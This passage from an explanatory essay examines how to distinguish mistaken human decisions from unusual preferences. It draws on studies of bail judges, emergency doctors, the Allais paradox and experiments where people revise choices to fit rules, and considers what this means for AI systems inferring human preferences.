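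De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a prejudice, and that the records alone cannot rule this out. The fifteen loan officers who shared a blind spot posed the same problem. If all of a bank's officers refuse under-21s out of prejudice, the method will record all those applicants as defaulters. That is worse than leaving the outcomes blank, because the model will learn the prejudice as a fact about repayment, and a test that includes the substituted outcomes will count its prejudiced predictions as correct.

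To reduce this risk, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions fall more heavily on some demographic groups than others. They say the check cannot be conclusive, because a difference between groups may reflect a real difference in risk, and a prejudice that affects every group equally would go undetected.

The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the under-21s it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay. The county could investigate a random sample of the reports its workers would dismiss, although this would put some families through an unnecessary investigation. To run the same test, a court would have to release people whom every judge considers too dangerous.

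## Telling a mistake from an unusual preference in real decisions

A judge who jails a low-risk defendant and releases a riskier one may have misjudged the risks. Or the judge may believe that jail would do the riskier defendant more harm, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that nobody recorded. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) worked out what an observer must assume to tell these explanations apart. The 2018 bail study compared a model with the pooled decisions of many judges. According to Rambachan's analysis, that comparison requires assuming that all the judges had the same aims and applied them equally to every defendant. Rambachan's test needs weaker assumptions and applies to one judge at a time.

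### What accurate beliefs would imply

A judge in this model can go wrong by releasing someone who then fails to appear in court, with loss *a*, or by detaining someone who would have appeared, with loss *b*. Only the relative size of the losses matters, so we can set *a* + *b* = 1. If a defendant has probability *p* of failing to appear, the expected loss is *ap* for release and *b*(1 − *p*) for detention. The judge therefore does best to release the defendant whenever *p* is at most *b*. For example, a judge with *b* = 0.3 accepts risks of up to 30%.

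The judge estimates p from the recorded characteristics and from private information, such as the defendant's manner in court. Rambachan assumes nothing about what the private information contains or how useful it is. The judge's beliefs are accurate if they match the true frequencies, so that 30% of the people the judge gives a 30% risk would fail to appear.

The model also needs an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some recorded characteristics do not affect the judge's costs. It divides the characteristics into x₀, which may affect a and b, and x₁, which may affect only the estimate of risk. Age belongs in x₀ if the judge might be more lenient towards young people. A past failure to appear belongs in x₁ if it matters to the judge only as a sign of risk.

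Defendants with the same x₀ all face the same cutoff. Everyone the judge releases has an estimated risk at or below it, so the failure rate among released people can't be above the cutoff in any subgroup. Everyone the judge detains has an estimated risk at or above it, so the rate at which detained people would have failed to appear can't be below the cutoff in any subgroup. For each x₀, therefore,

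max μ₁(x₀,x₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀,x₁),

where the maximum and minimum are over all values of x₁. Here μ₁ is the failure rate among released defendants, and μ̄₀ is the highest failure rate among detained defendants that the evidence allows. Rambachan calculates μ̄₀ from the records of other judges with comparable cases, as the bank did with its loan officers in the previous section.

Rambachan proved that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary for some set of costs and some private information to make all the judge's decisions sensible. If the condition fails, Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake.

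### Two groups of defendants

Suppose a judge decides 2,000 cases that look alike except for the defendant's age.

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 600 | 700 |
| Released and failed to appear | 240 | 70 |
| Failure rate among those released | 40% | 10% |
| Detained | 400 | 300 |
| Highest possible failure rate among those detained | 70% | 20% |

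The last row is calculated from the decisions of a more lenient judge with similar cases. That judge released 950 of 1,000 older defendants, and 80 failed to appear. Even if all 50 detained defendants would also have failed to appear, the total would be 130. The first judge's released defendants account for 70 of these, so at most 60 of the 300 that judge detained, or 20%, would have failed to appear. For the younger group, the lenient judge released 850 people, of whom 370 failed to appear, and the same calculation gives at most 70%.

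If age affects only the judge's estimate of risk, the judge must apply the same cutoff in both columns. Releasing young people who fail to appear 40% of the time requires a cutoff of at least 40%. Detaining older people who would fail to appear at most 20% of the time requires a cutoff of at most 20%. No cutoff meets both requirements. The judge's private information can't resolve the conflict, because accurate estimates for the released young people must still average 40%. The judge could detain 100 of those young people at random and release 100 of the detained older people instead. This would prevent about 40 failures to appear and cause at most about 20, without changing the number of people in jail.

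The lenient judge's record is essential here. Without it, we could not rule out that all 300 detained older defendants were certain to miss court and that the first judge somehow knew this. Any record would pass the test if the missing outcomes could take any value.

Some mistaken decision-makers pass the test too. The loan officer in the first section approved 80% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones, although 20% of each group would default. An officer whose cutoff for default risk was exactly 20% would be indifferent about every application, and could favour older people without misjudging anyone. The analyst can call the refusals mistakes only if they also know that the officer wants profit, which in that example makes any risk below one in three worth taking. The test can detect someone who ranks people in the wrong order, but not someone who is too strict with everybody.

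### If the judge does care about age

Suppose the judge believes that jail is especially harmful to young people. Age then belongs in x₀, and each age group can have its own cutoff. A cutoff of 40% for young people and 20% for older people would explain every decision in the table. These cutoffs imply that the judge considers wrongly jailing a young person two-thirds as bad as a failure to appear (0.4/0.6), and wrongly jailing an older person a quarter as bad (0.2/0.8). An analyst who assumed that the judge weighed these harms the same at every age would misread a strong preference as a mistake about risk. A machine that corrected this supposed mistake would jail more young people, which the judge was trying to avoid.

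If every recorded characteristic may affect how bad the judge considers each kind of error, the test can't reveal a mistake, as long as the evidence allows detained people to be at least as risky as released people with the same file. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem, and the exclusion restriction plays the role of their normative assumptions. The restriction is a relatively weak assumption, because the analyst only has to know which defendants the judge would be equally reluctant to jail by mistake, not how bad the judge thinks jail is.

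Rambachan suggests three ways to justify the choice. Researchers can follow earlier studies, appeal to a legal or social rule about what should not matter, or try several restrictions and report how the results change. Following earlier studies seems the weakest, because a convention among economists is not evidence about a particular judge. Appealing to a rule is easier to defend, but it changes what the result means. If the law tells judges to ignore age, a judge who fails the test has either misjudged risk or broken the rule, and the decisions alone don't show which. Trying several restrictions shows whether a finding depends on one of them, but it can't cover a motive that nobody thought to include.

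### Twenty-five judges in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in a sample of New York City bail cases from November 2008 to November 2013. They decided 243,118 cases, at least 5,000 each. That was still too few to compare every combination of characteristics, because the 569,256 cases in the full sample contained 134,062 combinations, an average of about four cases per combination.

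Rambachan therefore trained a model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort the 25 judges' defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The model was only moderately accurate. When one released defendant failed to appear and another appeared, it assigned the higher risk to the one who failed to appear about 69% of the time. A poor model makes the test more likely to miss real mistakes, but it doesn't make accurate judges look mistaken, because a judge with accurate beliefs would satisfy the inequality however an analyst grouped the defendants.

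The table shows the proportion of judges who failed the test under four exclusion restrictions. With 25 judges, a few could fail by chance, so the last column uses a correction that keeps the probability of even one false finding at 5%.

| Characteristics that may affect a judge's costs | Failed the test | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
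| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

People usually summarize this result as showing that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The figure refers to five of the 25 busiest judges, and the true number may be higher because the test misses many kinds of error. More judges failed when the test let their preferences depend on the severity of the charge, which is odd because the extra freedom should make decisions easier to explain. This is probably because Rambachan built new risk bands for each restriction, so the four rows don't compare the same groups of defendants.

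Whenever the data showed the direction of the judges' mistakes, the judges had underreacted to differences in risk. Suppose one defendant has an 80% chance of failing to appear and another a 20% chance, but the judge estimates 67% and 33%. The first defendant's odds of failing to appear are actually 16 times the second's (4 to 1 versus 1 to 4), but the judge's estimates make them only 4 times as high (2 to 1 versus 1 to 2). A judge like this releases too many of the riskiest people and detains too many of the safest. The largest errors were all in the two highest and two lowest risk bands, and most involved Black defendants.

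In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, a report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) found that every judge passed when the test covered only defendants in the middle of the risk range. They also estimated the smallest share of each judge's decisions that must be mistaken. Among judges who failed before the correction, this share ranged from 6% to 42%, with a median of 31%, if the judges' preferences could depend on defendants' race and age. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so judges there now work under different rules.

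### When court attendance is not the only aim

These results use New York's legal standard, failure to appear, which leaves out any crime that a released defendant commits. It also leaves out any harm that jail does to a particular defendant's work or family, unless that harm correlates with race, age or charge. A machine trained to predict one outcome will seem to outperform a person who was pursuing several, a problem that Kleinberg and colleagues called omitted-payoff bias.

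When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a failure to appear or a new arrest as misconduct, the share of judges who failed the test rose to at least 64%. When they treated failures to appear, non-violent arrests and violent arrests as separate outcomes, the share was at least 20%. Some judges fail under every definition, which makes it less likely that they were simply trying to prevent crime. But the gap between the two figures shows how much a count of mistaken judges depends on the chosen outcome.

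Changing the outcome doesn't help if the judge's other aim concerns something missing from the file. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in the courtroom. Suppose parents of young children miss court more often because they can't find childcare, and the judge is especially reluctant to jail them. The judge will knowingly release some high-risk people, and the test will count this as a mistake about risk. If parents were less likely than others to miss court, the same sympathy wouldn't cause this problem, because the judge would be releasing low-risk people. The result is in doubt only if the hidden characteristic raises both the risk and the judge's reluctance to detain, or lowers both. This objection is narrower than the general one that judges care about other things, though the childcare example doesn't seem far-fetched.

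### Replacing some decisions or all of them

A city that wanted to replace these judges with an algorithm would have to decide how bad it is to jail someone who would have come to court, relative to a failure to appear. Rambachan simulated the change for many values of this ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, the city would release anyone whose risk of failing to appear was below 0.5/1.5, or one in three. Because of the missing outcomes, Rambachan compared the lowest social welfare consistent with the data under each policy.

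At most costs, using the algorithm in all the cases of the judges who had failed the test improved this worst-case welfare. At costs between 0.3 and 0.8, it made no difference or made things worse. Full automation reduced worst-case welfare by up to 25% at some costs. In the range from 0.3 to 0.8, the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did, so there was little difference in leniency to correct. The judges probably also had useful private information about medium-risk defendants, which would have been lost by replacing them.

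A second simulation replaced the judges only in the two highest and two lowest risk bands. This was never worse than the judges' own decisions, whatever weight was given to the harm of jail, and it improved worst-case welfare by up to 20%. Rambachan calls it potentially a free lunch, since people who disagree about how bad jail is could all accept it. But the bands were chosen by looking at the same judges' errors, so the policy needs to be checked on new cases. It also treats failure to appear as the only reason to detain anyone. For judges who had passed the test, full automation could make matters worse over a range of weights on the harm of jail.

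### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In many American courts, judges now see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk from one to six and recommended release or detention. Across 37,855 cases, the judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

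A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have failed to appear or been arrested again. They estimated outcomes for detained defendants by extending the trend from lenient judges, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

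They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of six percentage points. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people judges released and an estimated 14.7% among all defendants, including those in jail. If that estimate is right, releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, although it would have increased total misconduct.

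Angelova and colleagues assume that judges aim to prevent any failure to appear or new arrest, the only outcomes local law allowed them to consider. This assumption is stronger than Rambachan's because it gives each judge a single cutoff for all defendants. They tested it by counting only failures to appear, only new arrests or only arrests for violence, and the results were similar. When they weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Within every group defined by race, age, education or severity of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse.

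These checks make it hard to argue that the judges had some other aim related to those characteristics. They can't rule out that judges showed mercy to people because of circumstances that were not in the data. However, judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had less opportunity than judges in most courts to learn something the researchers couldn't see.

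### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues call the better judges high-skill, but they define the group loosely to include every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. The high-skill judges had an average misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' average was 3.5 points above it.

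The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. The groups did not differ noticeably in experience, sex, race or political affiliation. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a separate model to predict each group's decisions from the information the algorithm used. The two models performed almost identically. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's psychologists had. The high-skill judges did better than theirs, which suggests they departed from their usual pattern for good reasons. Replacing a person with a model of that person therefore improves some people's decisions and worsens others', and an average over all judges would not show this.

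The low-skill judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed. In a survey, the low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money.

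High-skill judges were also more likely to attach conditions to release, such as drug treatment or supervision, and less likely to demand money. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, part of these judges' advantage comes from helping defendants rather than predicting their behaviour. An imitator that learned only whom they released would not reproduce that part.

### Doctors who test the wrong patients

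We can learn more about the outcome when a doctor decides not to test for a heart attack than when a judge decides to detain a defendant. The test result is missing, but an untreated heart attack often has consequences that appear in later records. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) uses such records to study 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested patients for a blocked artery in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or heart surgery.

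The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment. They used it only to find groups of patients whom doctors might be testing too much or too little, then checked what happened to those patients. An inaccurate model could therefore cause them to miss doctors' errors but not to invent them.

Overall, testing cost about $90,000 per year of life saved, which looks worthwhile by the common American standard of $150,000. But testing the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, and 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

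At the same time, doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk fifth. This alone doesn't prove a mistake, because doctors can see how a patient looks and read the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECG data for the patients who had it, the model's predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them. Many of the model's disagreements with doctors had therefore come from data the model lacked.

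The later records provided better evidence. Among untested patients in the highest-risk tenth, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when this risk is above 2%. The researchers also compared shifts whose staff tested more or fewer patients. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of about a third. Among all patients, extra testing had no clear effect on health.

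Finding both over-testing and under-testing helps to rule out an unusual preference. Suppose testing is worthwhile for risks above 5%. A doctor who profits from each test might test patients with a 2% risk, but would still test those with a 20% risk. A doctor who dislikes testing would leave some patients with a 6% risk untested, but wouldn't test those with a 2% risk. Neither preference explains why a doctor would test low-risk patients and leave high-risk ones untested. As in Rambachan's test, the evidence of a mistake is that the doctor ranked patients in the wrong order.

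The doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in many of the high-risk patients they left untested, rather than recognising the danger and judging the patients too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients with known serious illnesses, and the remaining high-risk untested patients were 58.5 years old on average, close to the tested patients' 57.8. Many hadn't had an ECG, which doctors give to almost anyone they suspect of having a heart problem, including those too frail for surgery.

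The errors had a pattern that a machine could learn. The model that best predicted doctors' decisions was simpler than the one that best predicted test results, which resembles the New York judges' underreaction to risk. Doctors also gave too much weight to conspicuous symptoms, especially chest pain. A model trained to imitate their decisions would test too many people with chest pain and overlook patients whose heart attacks looked like something else. Paying doctors to order fewer tests wouldn't correct this, because doctors and shifts with lower testing rates had fewer useless tests but also missed more of the patients who needed one.

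This study uses two standards. For tested patients, the standard is whether the test led to treatment at an acceptable cost, set at no more than $150,000 per year of life. This leaves out reassurance and any other benefit of a negative result. For untested patients, the standard is whether they had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, which misses non-fatal problems treated at other hospitals. Most people would accept survival as a standard for emergency medicine more readily than court attendance as the whole purpose of bail. Even so, the $150,000 limit is a judgment about what a year of life is worth, and neither standard accounts for whether the patient wanted the test.

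## Asking people which of their own choices were mistakes

Rambachan's test checks whether a single attitude to risk can explain all of one judge's decisions. A researcher who found decisions that conflict could show them to the judge and ask which was wrong. If people can recognise their own errors, their answers would identify the mistakes, which a record of behaviour alone does not. Psychologists and economists have tried this since the 1960s, mostly with choices between gambles. A gamble is fully described by its prizes and probabilities, so people can't explain an odd choice by citing information missing from the record, as a judge could by citing something seen in the courtroom.

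### Savage changes his mind

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to make two choices between gambles. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives the prizes in millions of francs. The table presents the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, as Savage later came to think of them.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
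|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Gamble 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Savage chose gamble 1 over gamble 2, and gamble 4 over gamble 3. Many people do the same. Gamble 1 makes them rich for certain, and they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. In the second choice they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, so they choose the larger prize.

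But Savage had come to Paris to present a theory of rational choice that rules this out. In expected utility theory, a person gives each prize a value u and picks the gamble with the highest average value. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 reduces in the same way to the opposite inequality, so no values of u can satisfy both. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, so they give no reason to prefer either gamble. On the other 11 tickets, choosing between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to choosing between gambles 3 and 4. Under Savage's "sure-thing principle", people should ignore tickets that make no difference.

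An IRL program that assumes people maximise expected reward would have to treat at least one of these choices as an error, but the choices don't show which. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount how Savage decided which of his own choices was wrong. He pictured the tickets, found that he now preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4, and concluded that he had corrected an error, although his first answer still attracted him. He compared himself to a man who is about to add a $93.85 radio to a car costing over $2,000 because the difference seems trifling, but then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

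According to Mongin, Allais drew the opposite conclusion. Allais believed that prudent, rational people could make these choices after full reflection, and that the theory was therefore wrong about rationality. He didn't mean the puzzle mainly as evidence that people break the theory's rules.

### Two arguments and a second chance

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would change their answers as Savage had. Their 29 participants first answered Allais's two choice problems. Those who gave Savage's original answers then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S, while the rest read a defence of Allais's answers by a fictional Dr A. Everyone then chose again.

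Dietrich and colleagues report that 59% gave Allais's answers at first, that most people in both groups kept their choices, and that Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. Mongin reports the same share, 17 of 29, but as the result after people had read the arguments. On either account, the argument for the sure-thing principle did not persuade most people.

The choices of 29 people between imaginary prizes are weak evidence, but a later repeat with 147 people and real prizes had a similar result. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after reading an argument, but many people changed their answers. Of those who had broken the principle, 53% obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of those who had obeyed it, 36% switched to Allais's answers after reading Allais's argument.

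The kind of violation also changed. Before the arguments, people broke the principle in Allais's direction and in the reverse direction about equally often. Afterward, 50 of the 61 violations matched Allais's answers. People seem to have given up the reverse choices, which nobody had defended, and this is some evidence that those choices were errors. Whether people called Allais's own answers errors depended on which argument they had just read.

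The order of rating and choosing also matters. In a second experiment, which Mongin describes, Slovic and Tversky asked new participants to rate the two arguments before making any choices. The ratings leaned towards Allais, but the choices that followed clearly favoured Savage. A machine would therefore learn a different standard of error from the ratings than from the choices. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments, and Tversky soon turned to studying how people behave instead of whether they are rational.

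Interviewers may also influence people's answers. In a 1968 experiment by MacCrimmon, business people moved towards the standard theory after discussing their answers with the experimenter, who may have persuaded them while trying to explain the options. To avoid this, Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices.

People may also agree with almost any rule that sounds sensible. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson asked 19 people to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. Ten people chose exactly as the standard theory requires in the questions modelled on Allais's, but on average they rated its rules lower than a conflicting rule that favours certainty. Average ratings were above 5, which Mongin takes as a sign that people accepted the rules too readily.

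### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) measure experimentally how readily people agree that their own choices were mistakes. They call a choice a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would have chosen differently had they known that it did. They asked people which rules they wanted to follow, gave them chances to break those rules, and watched what they did about the conflicts.

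The 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. They first saw rules illustrated with coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries. One rule was transitivity, which requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Another was independence, which requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Allais's answers violate independence. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their earnings.

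Participants also saw the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A when you prefer A to B and B to C. Anyone who accepted rules out of confusion, laziness or a wish to please would accept these too. About 85% of participants accepted the sensible rules, and only about 11% accepted their opposites.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices, many of which earlier studies had used to make people break the rules. Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

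Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with the rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. The table shows what they did, along with results from a later online version. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people did both or made changes that left a conflict.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed the choice to fit |
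|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Same answer to the same question | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposites of the six rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

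When people resolved a conflict between a choice and a rule, they usually changed the choice if the rule was sensible and dropped the rule if it was absurd. This contrast is the study's best evidence that people can recognise some of their own mistakes, and it is strongest for simple rules such as transitivity.

People may not resolve a conflict between their choice and a rule they accepted, even if they don't stand by the choice. Under the dominance rule, people should take a lottery if it gives them a better chance of beating any given amount of money. More people accepted this rule (90%) than any other, but those who broke it corrected their choice in only 29% of conflicts. It is hard to think of a considered reason for wanting the worse lottery, so many of them probably didn't understand the explanation or didn't want to make the effort.

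Fatigue seems to be one reason people left conflicts alone. They left 31% alone at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people faced more conflicts, and the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%.

### When the opposite rule does equally well

The online version tested independence on 500 people. They were asked directly whether they wanted to keep the rule, and whether to keep their own choices or switch to the ones the rule would make. Three-quarters had accepted independence and a quarter had accepted its opposite. But when people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time for either rule.

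This is a serious problem for using revisions as labels. If people revise their choices equally often to fit a rule and its reverse, a revision is weak evidence of which choice was wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similarity to noisier answers online. The difference between the two rules was also too small to be conclusive in the laboratory, where only 29 conflicts involved the opposite of independence.

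In the online results, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. People who changed their choices to fit the rule took about 28 seconds to respond, while those who dropped it took about 41.

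A quick response can be a sign of a strong preference, but Nielsen and Rehbeck also suggest that some people use a rule to settle choices they find difficult. One participant reported switching to the rule's answers on exactly the questions they had found most troubling. Such a person may be switching to avoid a hard decision, without having discovered a mistake.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) finds only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether people regard such violations as mistakes. Some follow Nielsen and Rehbeck in asking about abstract rules, while others confront people with their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't claim that violating these rules is a mistake in general.

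A rule can also expose a conflict without showing which decision to correct. Suppose the loan officer accepts the rule that applicants with identical finances should get the same answer, then learns that an older applicant got a loan and a younger one with the same finances didn't. Approving both would satisfy the rule, but so would refusing both. The bank has to rely on the officer to choose between them, and that choice might depend on how tired the officer is or what they have just read.

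### Keeping only the choices that agree

Economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They normally assume that people choose what is best for them, but this assumption is hard to maintain when a person's choices conflict with each other. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose discarding choices made under conditions known to mislead people, then using only the rankings on which the remaining choices agree.

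In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain looks left before stepping into the road and fails to see a car coming from the right. Evidence about attention and habit shows that the visitor misunderstood the options, so an economist can exclude this choice when inferring the visitor's preferences, without first deciding what the visitor values.

Bernheim and Rangel use the remaining choices to rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If two choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other. The rankings can't be circular, provided the person always chooses something, because if A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, the person could never choose any of the three when all were available.

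Suppose the bank has money for one more loan and wants to know which of four applicants the loan officer favours. A and D are older, while B and C are younger. The applicants rank B, A, C, D from strongest finances to weakest. The officer's order of preference depends on the conditions.

| Conditions | Officer's order of preference |
|---|---|
| Morning, ages shown | A, D, B, C |
| Morning, ages hidden | B, A, C, D |
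| End of the day | Whoever's file is on top |

If the bank keeps all these choices, it can't rank anybody, because late in the day the officer will choose any applicant over any other. The bank can reasonably discard those late choices, since a file's position in a pile isn't evidence about the applicant. Three of the six possible comparisons then have a clear answer. A ranks above C and D, and B ranks above C. The bank can rule out C and D, but it can't choose between A and B.

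Each of the three unresolved comparisons is between an older and a younger applicant, and the bank can settle them only by discarding another condition. If it decides that seeing ages misleads the officer, the order is B, A, C, D. If it decides that hiding ages withholds relevant information, the order is A, D, B, C. Whether the officer's age bias remains in the ranking therefore depends on which condition the bank considers misleading.

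Allais's gambles raise the same difficulty. Savage preferred gamble 4 when he saw the probabilities and gamble 3 when he pictured the tickets. Unless one of these descriptions is misleading, Bernheim and Rangel's method does not rank the two gambles. This seems more honest than declaring one gamble better, but a machine that has to act would still need a way to choose.

### Assuming what people want

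In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) are more willing to infer what people want from mistaken choices. They argue that behaviour can reveal a mistake, but only when combined with an assumption about what people want.

Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads four times in a row. A person can choose between a ticket that pays $10 if the next toss is heads and one that pays $9 if it is tails, and they take the $9 ticket. If the person cares only about money, they must think tails is more likely than heads, which is false. An economist could conclude that the person would be better off with the other ticket, even though they turned it down.

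If the person enjoys backing tails, the choice may not be a mistake. Offering the same tickets before the first toss would help test this. A constant fondness for tails wouldn't explain why someone chose heads then and tails later. They could still enjoy betting against a streak, and no series of bets would rule out every such taste. At some point the economist has to assume that people don't care about the coin, much as Rambachan had to assume that some of a defendant's characteristics don't affect a judge's costs.

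This assumption is easy to accept for a coin but would be harder for the loan officer, because the dispute is about whether the officer cares about age.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

These approaches assume that at least some errors hide what a person really wants from an observer. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this picture is often wrong. According to the paper, many behavioural economists imagine a person as a perfectly consistent reasoner inside a psychological shell that distorts the reasoner's wishes. On this view, removing the distortions would reveal a complete set of consistent preferences. But psychologists can explain how people choose without mentioning such a reasoner, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe in one.

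They make the argument with the example of a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. If this customer had perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control, the customer would know everything about the cake and the fruit, and might notice the effect of the display. But none of these abilities determines which of the two to want. Some people just feel more like cake when they see it first, and there is no error in their reasoning to correct.

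Dietrich and colleagues, including Sugden, find no such step in Savage's first answers. Allais had stated every prize and probability, so Savage had the relevant information, and nothing suggests that he misread it or acted against his better judgement. At most, he overlooked another way of picturing the gambles. His new preference came from picturing the tickets, and he sided with it because he approved of looking at gambles that way. His approval is unsurprising, since his own theory described gambles that way.

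Someone else could follow all of Savage's steps and reach a different conclusion. After noticing that they had two opposite preferences, they might drop the new one, or the old one might return as soon as they looked at the probabilities again. Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage could reason his way to consistency and could encourage others to try, but they deny that this entitles an expert to correct the choices of people who haven't been persuaded.

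Their objection is to policies that steer people away from supposed errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of such policies, want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". A policy that applies to everyone would need a standard of error that nearly everyone accepts, and the experiments on Allais's gambles suggest that the sure-thing principle isn't one. A machine that corrects millions of users with a single model of human error would need such a standard too.

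One reply is that correcting a false belief doesn't require an inner rational agent. The diner who walked to the closed noodle shop would admit the mistake on reaching the door. Dietrich and colleagues allow for errors of this kind, such as misunderstanding the available options. The disagreement is about how many other inconsistent choices should also count as mistakes.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment also shows that people have some standards of consistency of their own. When participants learned that they had given different answers to the same question, they made the answers consistent in 79% of conflicts. Sunstein has argued that evidence should settle whether people want help avoiding their errors, and the answer may well differ by kind of error. Bernheim and Rangel can also reply that their method is meant only to summarise choices, not to uncover anything that underlies them, though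 this leaves its rankings incomplete.

The critics' case is most convincing when people have all the facts and their choice still depends on how somebody presents the options, as with the cake or Allais's gambles. It is less convincing for the emergency doctors who tested the wrong patients for heart attacks, because their aim was clear.

### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether preferences are the right target for AI systems. In their view, the values behind a person's preferences may not fit on a single scale. A loan officer may care about both the bank's money and keeping families housed, without a fixed rate of exchange between the two. Some hard cases would then have no right answer for a machine to infer, however well it modelled the officer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires maximising expected utility,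 so they don't regard a gap in someone's preferences as an error.

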